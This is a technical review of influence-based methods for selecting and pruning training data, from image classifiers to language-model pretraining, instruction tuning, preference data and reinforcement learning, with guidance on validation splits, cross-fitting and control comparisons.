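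*Limitations of Influence-Based Dataset Compression for Waste Classification* (Aberger, Brensberger and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer warning. The researchers photographed plastic waste on a conveyor belt and cropped 14,978 objects in seven classes from the images. They used 70% of these for training, and a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 76.17% on the test set. They then used TracIn at four checkpoints to find the 50 most helpful training images for each class, about 3% of the training set in total, and trained a new network on those.

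The network trained on the selected images did significantly worse than the full-data model, and also worse than a network trained on a random sample of the same size. Aberger and colleagues computed the scores against images from the test set and then evaluated every network on that same test set. This overlap should favour the selected images, so the comparison probably understates how poor the selection was.

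Many of the top-ranked images for a class belonged to other classes. TracIn multiplies gradients without correcting for their size, so images that are hard for the network to classify can get very high scores. Aberger and colleagues recommend TracIn for finding ambiguous images and blurred class boundaries, and advise against using it to choose a training set.

### Rare images and wrong labels

Rare images can get the same scores as mislabelled ones. Feldman and Zhang measure how far a network memorises an image by comparing two probabilities:

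(chance of predicting its label after training with it) − (chance of predicting its label after training without it).

Suppose a network correctly classifies the only photograph of an unusual bee 95% of the time when trained on it and 10% of the time otherwise. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" can get the same score, because in both cases the other training images don't lead the network to predict the label. But only the bee photograph helps the network classify new images.

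Scores based on a validation set can separate them only if the validation set contains similar bees. Suppose one image in 5,000 is of that kind. A training set of 45,000 images would contain about nine, and a validation set of 5,000 would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the scores of the nine training images would reflect only their effects on other kinds of image, and a developer could easily drop all nine as harmful.

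To estimate memorisation, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each using a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. Removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images, even though the memorised images included mislabelled and highly ambiguous ones.

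On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had such a large effect.

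Wang, Huan and Li reported a gain about as large as the loss Feldman and Zhang measured, after dropping a similar number of CIFAR-100 images, so the choice of images can matter far more than the number removed. Feldman and Zhang's loss would probably be smaller on new data, because they used the test images to choose which training images to remove. Some pairs of training and test images were also near-duplicates. Near-duplicates made up almost all of the pairs with effects above 40 points, but more than 80% of the effects were smaller than that.

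Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut relevant to developers who compute scores from a network's last layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then repeated their analysis by retraining only its last layer. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

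Correcting suspicious images may be better than dropping them. *DiffInf* (2026) tests both on photographs of faces, using self-influence to find images that conflict with their labels. Dropping these images gave an accuracy of 81.23% for predicting age and 93.42% for recognising expressions, while correcting them with an image generator gave 83.37% and 94.24%. According to the paper, dropping images with high self-influence can distort the training data when those images show rare conditions.

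### Better averages at the expense of one class

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on one class falls. Nahin and colleagues tested their class-by-class influence scores on CIFAR-10. For each class, they removed the 10% of training images that seemed most harmful to it and retrained a small ResNet. Accuracy rose on the targeted class, but the effects on other classes were mixed. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation above 0.8 across all classes, so a developer could have anticipated many of the losses.

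The same estimates can also be used to reweight the training images instead of removing any. The method searches for weights that help chosen classes while limiting the harm to the others. On a part of ImageNet with 55,000 training images in 11 broad classes, applying it for one epoch to improve four classes raised average accuracy by 2.0 points. One of the chosen classes gained 13.7 points, while three other classes lost between 4.7 and 6.5 points.

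Changes of this size also occurred without reweighting. In an ordinary epoch from the same starting point, one class lost 12.9 points and another gained 11.7, while the average barely changed. The class that lost 6.5 points under reweighting gained 6.8 in the ordinary epoch, so it ended 13.3 points lower than it did with standard training. Since class accuracies vary this much from one epoch to the next, a developer needs several runs to tell whether selection has harmed a particular class.

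## Results for language models

Influence-based selection has beaten random selection in at least one study of every stage of language-model training. The gains are usually only one to three percentage points, and simpler methods often achieve about half that. The larger gains come from procedures that don't just keep the top-ranked examples. One balances the data sources, and another keeps examples with intermediate scores.

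### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Computing a gradient for every document takes too long at this scale. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LESS, the gradient-comparison method mentioned earlier, on a model with 410 million parameters trained on 25 billion tokens. Selecting the text with LESS multiplied the total computation by 39 and raised average accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.6%. Selection is also difficult because the model changes a lot during pretraining, so a document that helps early on may be useless later.

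MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) deals with both problems by training a small model to predict influence. It takes one training step of the main model on each document in a sample separately and records how much the validation loss changes. The small model, already pretrained, learns to predict these changes from the text. It then scores the other documents, and the main model trains on those with the best predictions. As pretraining continues, MATES repeats the measurements on the current main model and updates the small one. Like gradient similarity, these measurements don't capture how a document's effect develops over later steps.

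Hao and colleagues look several steps ahead and use no pretrained models. They split C4, a public collection of web pages, into five parts, one for each round of training. The first round trains the main model on random text. Each later round goes as follows:

1. Rate a small random sample of documents with a small rating model, and turn the ratings in each batch into weights that sum to one.
2. Train a small stand-in for the main model, called the proxy, for one to five steps on the weighted documents. A penalty keeps its predictions close to the main model's.
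3. Adjust the rating model so that the proxy's validation loss would fall.
4. Repeat these steps 3,000 times, then rate every document in this round's part of C4.
5. Train the main model for 10,000 steps on the 20% of documents with the highest ratings.

Step 3 applies the influence formula to the proxy and raises a document's rating if its influence score is lower (more helpful) than the weighted average of its batch. It approximates the inverse Hessian with three steps of gradient descent, a rougher method than conjugate gradients. If those steps start from zero with a step size of 0.01, they scale the gradient by about 0.03 in every direction with curvature well below 100, so the result is close to gradient similarity.

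MATES and BLISS use the same validation set, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on a long passage. The table shows average accuracy on nine other tasks, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning, after training on 25 billion tokens. The computation figures include data selection and are in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

| Selection | 410M model: computation | Accuracy | 1B model: computation | Accuracy |
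|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.35 | 44.5% | 17.67 | 46.4% |
| SemDeDup | 7.81 | 45.2% | 19.13 | 47.1% |
| MATES | 8.11 | 45.7% | 19.97 | 47.5% |
| BLISS | 8.08 | 45.9% | 19.53 | 47.9% |

SemDeDup removes documents whose embeddings are nearly the same as another document's. It uses no validation set and doesn't estimate influence, but it achieves about half of BLISS's gain over random selection. The comparison gives every method the same number of training tokens, but BLISS used 27% more computation than random selection for the smaller model and 11% more for the larger one. That extra computation could have been used to train on more randomly selected text.

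The gain over random selection is more certain than the ranking of BLISS and MATES. Combining the standard errors of the nine tasks gives an error of about 0.45 points for each average, which is larger than BLISS's lead over MATES at either size. Training runs also differ by chance. Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on the text that each method had selected for the 1B model. In the first round both versions used random text, yet the MATES version reached 45.9% accuracy and the BLISS version 45.2%. By the third round BLISS led by 49.0% to 47.6%, a gap twice as large, but after the first round this test had no control model trained on random text.

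BLISS has a clearer advantage in selection time. It took 11.8 hours to select data for the 1B model, compared with 30.3 hours for MATES, but needed more memory.

### The choice of validation task

Hao and colleagues also guided the selection with three other validation sets: SQuAD (reading comprehension), ARC-E (science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). They trained the 410M model on 10 billion tokens each time. With each set, BLISS beat random selection on most of the nine test tasks, but not on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

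Using LAMBADA as the validation set gave the highest average, about 44.7%, which was 1.15 points above random selection. A mixture of all four validation sets, though broader, gave 44.08%. Hao and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA gives a more coherent signal, but the difference between the two scores is small enough to be noise.

A single task can decide comparisons like these. With a larger proxy, the nine-task average fell from 44.7% to 44.1%. Accuracy on BoolQ fell from 58.9% to 51.3%, which alone would lower the average by 0.84 points, more than the whole 0.6-point decline. The main results avoid overlap between validation and test tasks because LAMBADA, the validation task, isn't one of the nine. ARC-E and PIQA are, so selection guided by either could look better than it is.

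### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good answers. LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual starting point for selecting this data with gradients. The developer first fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on a small random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, LESS computes a gradient for every example in the pool and for a few examples of the target task. It compresses the gradients to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products. In the convention used here, the score is

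sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ cos(g_val(θₜ), Γᵢ(θₜ)),

where ηₜ is the average learning rate around checkpoint t. Γᵢ is the step that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would take for example i. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient using its recent history, so this step can point in quite a different direction from the plain gradient. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which would otherwise favour short texts.

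Xia and colleagues reported that training on the best 5% of the data often produced a better model than training on the whole pool. Later tests have been less favourable, including the comparison with Train on Validation described earlier. Su and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which many selection methods did worse than random selection on large pools.

In their own experiment, described earlier, half of the pool was maths problems from a set called GSM8K, but the top-scoring examples were all maths problems. They used 100 GSM8K validation examples to guide the selection. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, repeated the experiment with three random pools and tested each model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

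| Selection | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 19.6% | 23.7% | 35.6% | 26.3% |
| Random | 52.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| Random, with the prompt lengths of the top scores | 35.6% | 43.4% | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Top scores within quotas, all gradients recomputed | 66.1% | 45.3% | 54.4% | 55.3% |
| Top scores within quotas, 30% recomputed | 61.6% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 51.0% |

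Most of the 13-point average loss from selecting the top-scoring examples comes from the first pool, where the gap was 33 points; in the third pool there was no gap. Retraining on an identical selection changed accuracy by up to 8.9 points, so the true average loss could be much smaller. Still, on a second set of maths word problems, the top-scoring selection did worse than the random one in all three pools.

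The gain from adding quotas is more consistent. With all gradients recomputed, selection with quotas beat random selection by 13, 17 and 19 points in the three pools. The quotas took half of the examples from each source, split equally among four equal-sized groups by prompt length. A random sample has nearly the same proportions, so the gain must come from using the scores to choose examples within each group, not from balance alone.

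The reason balance matters so much is less clear. In a smaller test on 200 problems from the first pool's run, length quotas alone gave 10.0% accuracy, source quotas alone gave 41.0%, and both together gave 65.5%. Raising the share of maths problems from 50% to 80% lowered accuracy to 35.0%, although the test consisted entirely of maths problems. An answer counted only if it matched exactly and appeared within 256 tokens, and Su and colleagues note that all of the accuracies are below published results for the original model. Some of the differences may reflect how the models format and finish their answers rather than how well they do maths.

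The method also loses much of its advantage without source labels. Quotas based on gradient clusters gave 57.9% on the first pool, compared with 66.1% for the labelled quotas and 52.9% for random selection. The experiment had no control that ranked examples by text similarity within the quotas, so it doesn't show whether computing gradients was necessary.

### Pruning preference data

Preference data consists of pairs of responses with a label showing which one a person preferred. Developers use it to train a reward model, which rates responses, or to train the language model directly. Estimates of the share of noisy pairs range from 20% to 40%, so there should be many harmful examples to remove.

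Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries by fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on Llama-3.2-1B. They used conjugate gradients to compute each training pair's influence on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the most harmful pairs, retrained from the original checkpoint, and measured how often the model preferred the right summary in 1,000 test pairs. The controls were random removal and gradient similarity.

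Removing 10% of the training pairs gave the best result, a 1.5% gain in accuracy over training on all the data. The gain was not statistically significant, since the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.5 points with 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as with the full data, so the method may be more useful for saving computation than for improving the model.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that influence pruning beat both controls at 10% removal, while gradient similarity did about as well as random removal. However, the influence and gradient similarity rankings largely agreed on which pairs were worst. If the two methods removed mostly the same pairs, a difference in accuracy is more likely to be noise than a benefit of the Hessian.

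Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity left the reward model no more accurate than guessing, while removing the top 30% by influence left it with about 56% accuracy. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly around harmful examples. Another possible reason is their solver, which estimated the Hessian from a new batch of 20 training pairs in every round. Conjugate gradients assumes that the Hessian stays the same between rounds, so the changing batches add error to the influence scores but not to gradient similarity.

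To save computation, the experiment also left out the text being summarized. A person may have preferred a summary because it was more accurate, which the reward model could not assess without that text. Many correct labels would then look like noise, so a larger test with the full text might give different results.

### Keeping the middle of the ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the pairs with the most helpful scores can be nearly as bad a choice as the most harmful ones. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a margin,

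Δ = β [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))],

where p is the response's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss is −ln σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. After each of five epochs they scored every pair by gradient similarity to 3,000 validation pairs, divided the pairs into thirds, and continued training on each third separately. They followed the loss and the margin on 300 test pairs:

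- With the most harmful third, the test loss rose and the average margin fell below zero.
- With the most helpful third, the margin kept rising, but the test loss fell at first and then rose.
- With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin rose.

The average margin and the loss can both rise if a few pairs gain very large margins while many others lose a little. Increasing an already large margin barely lowers the loss, so the many small declines outweigh the few large gains.

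Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the validation labels, which are an imperfect guide to what people in general want because people disagree about which response is better. A pair with an extremely helpful score may match the quirks of those labels. Keeping the middle of the ranking excludes both the pairs that contradict the validation set and those that fit it too closely.

Whether this argument works for random labelling errors depends on the stage of training. Suppose a share τ of the validation labels are wrong, and let Δ be the margin in favour of the truly better response. A pair's average pull towards the right ordering is then σ(−Δ) − τ. At the start of training Δ is zero, so errors in 20% of the labels reduce every pair's pull from 0.5 to 0.3. The validation gradient gets shorter but keeps its average direction, and the ranking stays the same apart from sampling noise.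 Later, a pair with a margin of 2 has a pull of 0.12 without errors and −0.08 with them, so it pushes the gradient the wrong way. Random errors therefore matter more after the model has learned to separate the responses. Consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, can distort the ranking from the start.

The result could also have a simpler cause. Top-ranked examples tend to resemble each other, as described earlier, which would narrow what the model learns even if every validation label were right. Also comparing the thirds with a random sample of the same size would have helped show how much of the middle third's advantage comes from its scores and how much from its variety.

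### Cheaper scores for preference pairs

Scoring 5,000 pairs by gradient similarity took almost ten hours for Llama-3.2-1B, so Zhang and colleagues used two faster measures in their main tests. One is the drop in a pair's loss after training a copy of the model on the validation set, the same idea as in Train on Validation. The other is the pair's current margin. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both measures, which took five minutes. These selections overlapped by 70% to 78% with those based on the gradient scores.

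For the larger tests, they held back 20% of the full UltraFeedback data for validation and trained five models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 52% to 64% of the remaining pairs. A language model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of its starting model. These are the win rates after DPO for the two largest models, on UltraFeedback's own test prompts and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of instructions.

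| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B: UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B-Base: UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Best 64% by an external reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Middle range on both measures, 64% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 71.5% |

The advantage over random selection is 6 to 11 points here, much larger than in the pretraining studies. Filtering with a reward model gives more than half of that gain in three of the four columns. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an existing method that selects pairs by their reward margins did slightly better than the influence-based method on UltraFeedback (67.8%) and slightly worse on AlpacaEval (71.1%). On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4 to 6 points behind. For some models, estimating influence may therefore add little to a good measure of the margin.

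The headline improvement of 13.58% over training on all the data is relative. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the reported 11.42% improvement is about 9 percentage points. The selection also depends on the validation pairs, which make up a fifth of the original data and are not counted in the "52% to 64%".

These tests mostly evaluate the two quick measures rather than influence itself. Zhang and colleagues trained only the smallest model, Pythia-410M, on data selected using the gradient scores. The model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 85.4% with this selection, compared with 86.1% when the quick measures were used and 76.0% with a random selection. This suggests that the middle of the influence ranking is also useful, at least for a small model.

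### Pruning worked solutions

*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* selects training data from LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of maths problems with long worked solutions. The study first fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all of LIMO and tests it on 500 maths problems before and after. Some answers change from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong. The study then uses the EK-FAC approximation to estimate each solution's influence on the model's answers to both groups of problems. Its best rule drops the 10% of solutions that contribute least to the new right answers and most to the new wrong ones.

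Three controls also removed 10%. One removed solutions at random, one kept solutions that the model found neither very predictable nor very surprising, and one, called RDS+, kept those whose embeddings were most similar to the validation problems. The table shows accuracy on three test sets that didn't guide the selection.

| Selection | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
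| Random 90% | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Middling predictability | 80.5% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Embedding similarity (RDS+) | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Influence, best rule | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

Influence selection came first or joint first on all three benchmarks, but its lead was small. On GSM8K it beat random removal by 2.7 points and the predictability rule by only 0.6. On OlympiadBench it tied with embedding similarity. On AMC23 it gave two more correct answers out of 320 than random removal. The results come from one training run per setting. The two other influence rules tested scored 78.8% and 79.2% on GSM8K, below both of the simpler methods.

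Random removal also beat training on all of LIMO on each of these tests. Training on less data should normally make the model slightly worse, so this is another sign that the differences include a lot of noise. The choice of checkpoint may add to the noise, because the study picked each run's best checkpoint using the same 500 problems that had guided the selection.

The selection didn't carry over to another model. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained on the solutions chosen for Llama, no method was consistently best, and GSM8K accuracy was between 95.7% and 95.8% with every method. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their selections overlapped more within a family of models than between families. A selection made for one model should therefore be checked again before it is used for another.

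### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A problem's gradient depends on the model's own attempts, so keeping influence scores up to date would require new attempts at every problem. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 320 seconds to generate a batch of attempts, while computing the gradients and updating the model took 36 seconds.

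Their method, CROPI, reuses attempts that the initial model made before training:

1. Collect several attempts at every problem from the initial model. Leave out problems that it always or never solves, since they produce no gradient.
2. Compute each remaining problem's gradient under the current model. Multiply each token's contribution by its current probability divided by its original one, to account for how the model has changed.
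3. Keep a random 1% of the gradient's entries and compress them with a random projection.
4. Rank the problems by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the average gradient of each validation set. Combine the rankings by adding up 1/rank.
5. Train on the top 10% for 100 or 200 steps, then return to step 2.

The reused attempts give reasonable estimates. After 200 steps, the estimated gradient for 40 of 50 problems had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with one from fresh attempts. Discarding most of the gradient's entries in step 3 also helped. Projecting the full gradient preserved only about 13% of each problem's nearest neighbours, hardly better than chance, whereas keeping only a tenth of the entries before projecting preserved nearly 80%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors.

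The CROPI experiments used a pool of 47,000 maths problems to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The validation examples were at most 100 questions from each of the GSM8K and MATH test sets, and the reported scores exclude them. The remaining test questions still come from the same sources as the validation examples, so the scores show how CROPI performs with a very well-matched validation set. The table gives the average accuracy on the two test sets.

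| Training problems | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Random 10%, redrawn in each phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| 10% that the initial model sometimes solved, chosen once | 68.4% | 69.3% |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| CROPI | 69.5% | 70.3% |

CROPI beat a random control with the same training schedule by 2.2 points at both stages. But a simple filter on the initial model's success rate achieved about half of that gain. The filter matters because CROPI's first step leaves out more than half of the pool, while the random control apparently drew from all of it. If so, many of the control's problems would have taught the model nothing at first.

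Selecting problems by influence scores from the initial model alone was no better than using the success-rate filter after 1,000 steps, and worse than training on all the problems. The benefit therefore seems to depend on updating the scores as the model learns. A success-rate filter updated on the same schedule would be the natural comparison, since part of the benefit could come from updating any measure of difficulty.

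Zhu and colleagues emphasise that CROPI matches the accuracy of training on all the problems 2.66 times as fast, measured in training steps. Including the time for selection, the speedup is about 2.2. The difference looks smaller at a fixed time, since after 24 hours CROPI had reached 69.9% accuracy and ordinary training 69.3%. Accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a small lead in accuracy corresponds to many steps.

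On the targeted tests, CROPI finished 1.2 points ahead of training on all the problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.8 points ahead with a second 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for long reasoning. Neither comparison included a control trained on randomly selected problems. The problems CROPI selected were closer in meaning to the validation questions than random ones were, but no control selected problems by text similarity alone.

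### Synthetic data guided by a test set

*Optimsyn* uses influence to improve how new training data is written. A language model reads a document and writes a rubric, a set of instructions for a good question about it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, follows the rubric to write a question and answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rubric writer, using a reward based on the LESS formula. The reward is higher when the new example appears more helpful on the validation set.

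The medical validation questions come from the official test split of MedQA, and MedQA accuracy is also one of the paper's six medical results. The description of the experiments doesn't specify which split was used for that score, but the test split is the usual choice. If it was the test split, the reward favoured synthetic questions whose gradients matched those of questions also used in the final test.

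The overlap directly affects the MedQA score of 58.75% (the original Qwen3-8B-Base scored 51.45%) and any MedQA scores in the trials with other models. The model never trained on the MedQA questions, so the advantage may be small, but the paper gives no way to measure it. The paper's check for leaked test questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the questions influenced the reward but weren't in the training data. Even with this possible advantage, the model only tied with one trained on Medical-o1, an existing medical data set.

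The other five medical results are better evidence because they come from different benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.7% on PubMedQA and from 46.0% to 57.0% on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, but only from 10.4% to 10.8% on the biology and medicine questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The results for humanities and social sciences don't have the MedQA problem either, because their validation examples came from the development split of MMLU-Pro's history questions, which is separate from its test split.

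Even the unaffected results don't show how much the influence reward contributed. The main comparison is between *Optimsyn*'s data and other public data sets, and it includes no model trained on questions from the same generator without the reward. Much of the improvement could come from the generator itself, which has 235 billion parameters. The most direct evidence for the influence scores comes from fine-tuning on random subsets of the synthetic data. Differences in average influence accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy among subsets of 2,000 examples and 54% among subsets of 4,000.

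## Splitting the data and testing whether selection helped

To find out whether selection helped, a developer has to test the subset model on examples that played no part in choosing it, and compare it with models that had the same chances to improve. The procedure takes seven steps:

1. Set the test set aside before computing anything. Keep related examples, such as several scans of one patient, in the same set.
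2. Split the validation set at random into a scoring part and a choosing part.
3. Train the full-data model and compute every training example's influence score against the scoring part.
4. Build a subset for each candidate removal budget. Retrain on each subset with several random seeds and average its loss on the choosing part. Include a budget of zero, which gives the full-data model.
5. Pick the smallest budget whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. Write down the budget, the comparison models and the measure of success.
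6. Train the chosen subset model and the comparison models again with new seeds, because the winning budget may have won through a few lucky runs.
7. Measure all of these models on the test set, once.

If the result is disappointing, the developer can't adjust the budget and test again on the same examples, because the test set would then become a second choosing part. A new final measurement would need new examples.

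Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain why related examples belong together in step 1. If a model has to work on new people, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent examples. Splitting the recordings at random puts the same people on both sides, and repeating the split many times only gives a more stable estimate of how well the model works on people it has already seen. Influence scores computed with such a split would also favour training examples from people in the validation set.

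### Reporting on the examples that guided selection

The two-way design has no test set, so the subset model's results come from the same validation examples that guided the selection. In the error-free problem described earlier, with 1,000 training points and 100 validation points, dropping the lowest 5% would look like an almost perfect correction, even though it makes the model worse on new data.

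*Optimsyn* computed its scores on official test questions and defends this as fair because the questions never enter the training data. But a model can fit examples it never trains on. If a developer tunes the budget in the one-parameter problem to minimise the validation loss, the fit is the validation mean, the same result as training on the validation points alone.

### Is it worth splitting the validation set?

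Splitting the validation set leaves fewer examples for computing the scores, which makes them noisier. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying which of a model's predictions are reliable enough to use, describes the same trade-off. Its method builds eight candidate plans from one part of the data and uses another part to choose among them. The split helps only if it removes more selection bias than the smaller samples add in noise.

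Whether splitting helps can depend on the number of parameters. Suppose each point in the error-free problem has d independent coordinates instead of one, the training mean is exactly right, and the developer can try any budget. Using all 100 validation points for both scoring and choosing the budget moves the fit to the validation mean, where the expected true excess loss is 0.005 × d. With a 50/50 split, the scoring part determines only the direction of the move, and the choosing part determines its length. Half of the time, any move in that direction raises the loss on the choosing part, so the developer removes nothing. Averaged over both cases, the expected true excess loss is 0.005 for any d. Splitting therefore makes no difference with one parameter, but with ten it reduces the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.005.

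### Cross-fitting and nested cross-validation

Cross-fitting uses every validation example both to compute influence scores and to evaluate selections, but never to evaluate a selection that was based on that example. The developer divides the validation set into K equal parts, called folds. For each fold, the developer computes scores from the other folds, trains a model on the subset selected at each budget, and measures each model's loss on the remaining fold. The developer then chooses the budget with the lowest average loss and makes the final selection using scores from the whole validation set.

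The full-data model doesn't depend on the validation folds, so the developer trains it only once. With five budgets above zero and five folds, cross-fitting takes 1 + 5 × 5 + 1 = 27 training runs per seed, including the final one, compared with 7 for a single split.

Developers can cross-fit the training set too. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) divides a training set with unreliable labels in half and trains a network on each half. It keeps an example only if the network trained on the other half predicts its label. This prevents an example from being kept because a network memorised its wrong label.

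Cross-fitting doesn't replace the test set, because the lowest of several average losses is partly luck. If the data set is too small to spare a fixed test set, nested cross-validation can rotate that role as well. The developer divides all the data into outer folds, holds out each one in turn as the test set, and repeats the whole procedure on the rest. For ordinary tuning, Baygin and colleagues give the number of training runs as

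(outer folds) × (inner folds × candidate settings + 1).

Data selection adds one training run per outer fold, for the model that produces the scores. With five outer folds, five inner folds and five budgets, the total is 5 × (5 × 5 + 2) = 135 runs. That is just over two minutes of computing time for a logistic regression that trains in a second, but 135 days for a network that trains in a day. Using three inner folds reduces the total to 85 runs. For networks that are slow to train, Baygin and colleagues consider a single three-way split with a few seeds a reasonable compromise.

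Nested cross-validation measures how well the selection procedure works, and each outer fold may lead to a different budget. To get a final model, the developer runs the procedure once more on all the data. The outer folds share most of their training data, so the spread of their results doesn't give a proper standard error.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile for choosing a classifier. The alternative is to use the same cross-validation results to tune each classifier and to compare them. The paper warns that this can pick the wrong classifier if tuning inflates some classifiers' scores more than others'. Data selection is likely to have this problem, because it adds settings, such as the budget, that the full-data model doesn't have.

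### Comparison models

A model trained on the selected data can have a lower test loss than the full-data model even if the influence scores weren't useful. Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation for the improvement.

| Comparison model | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random removal of the same number of examples | Training on less data helped, whichever examples went |
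| Removal of the examples with the highest loss | Dropping hard examples was enough |
| Full data with retuned settings and equal computation | The subset model had better settings or more attempts |
| Validation examples added to training | The gain came from the information in the validation set |

The developer should draw several subsets for random removal, keeping the class proportions and training schedule the same as for the selected subset. If the selected examples share an obvious feature, another random control can match that feature, as Su and colleagues did with prompt length.

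Removing high-loss examples needs no validation gradient or Hessian. For a neural network, the developer should use the loss from an early checkpoint. Removing examples by loss can take too many from hard classes, so *ProMix* (2022), a method for training on data with wrong labels, groups examples by their given label and selects the low-loss ones within each group.

Retuning matters because the best settings depend on the data. Wang and colleagues used the same penalty setting for the full-data model and every subset model. Their formula adds a fixed penalty to a loss summed over the examples, so dropping 5% of the data makes the penalty about 5% stronger relative to the loss. The effect is probably small, but most of their gains were small too.

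Small changes in training settings can also reverse a comparison between data sets for language models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web data set, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version did better at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They recommend tuning the settings for each data set before comparing them. If that takes too much computation, they suggest training small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 data sets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models.

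A developer who can tune only one side of the comparison should tune the control. Jain and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for random selection and used it for their own method too, so tuning can't explain their gains. They also drew new training, validation and test sets for each of their ten runs.

A comparison at equal computation has to count the training runs that selection needs. Scoring the data and trying five budgets takes at least six runs, so the full-data baseline should also get six. The developer could use them to try six penalty strengths or to average the predictions of several full-data models.

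### Training on the validation examples

Clean validation examples are valuable training data, so using them for selection is worthwhile only if it works better than training on them directly. In the contaminated problem from earlier, 100 of the 1,000 training points are at −3, the other 900 average the true mean of 0, and the 100 validation points are clean.

Pooling the two sets gives 1,100 points, and the bad ones shift the pooled mean to −300/1,100 = −0.273. The expected true excess loss is half of 0.273², plus a little for noise, or about 0.037. The validation mean has no bias and a variance of 1/100, so using it alone gives an expected excess loss of 0.005.

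| Method | Expected true excess loss |
|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.045 |
| Mean of training and validation points together | 0.037 |
| Validation mean | 0.005 |
| Validation mean with weight 0.9, training mean with weight 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| Selection until the fit matches the validation mean | 0.005 |

Selection beats the pooled mean by a wide margin here but only ties with the validation mean. A developer who compared it only with the pooled mean would credit the scores with a gain that is available without any training data. When fewer than about 36 of the training points are bad, the pooled mean is the stronger baseline, so selection has to beat the better of the two. It can if it removes the bad points and no others, because the remaining 900 points give a more precise estimate of the mean than the 100 validation points.

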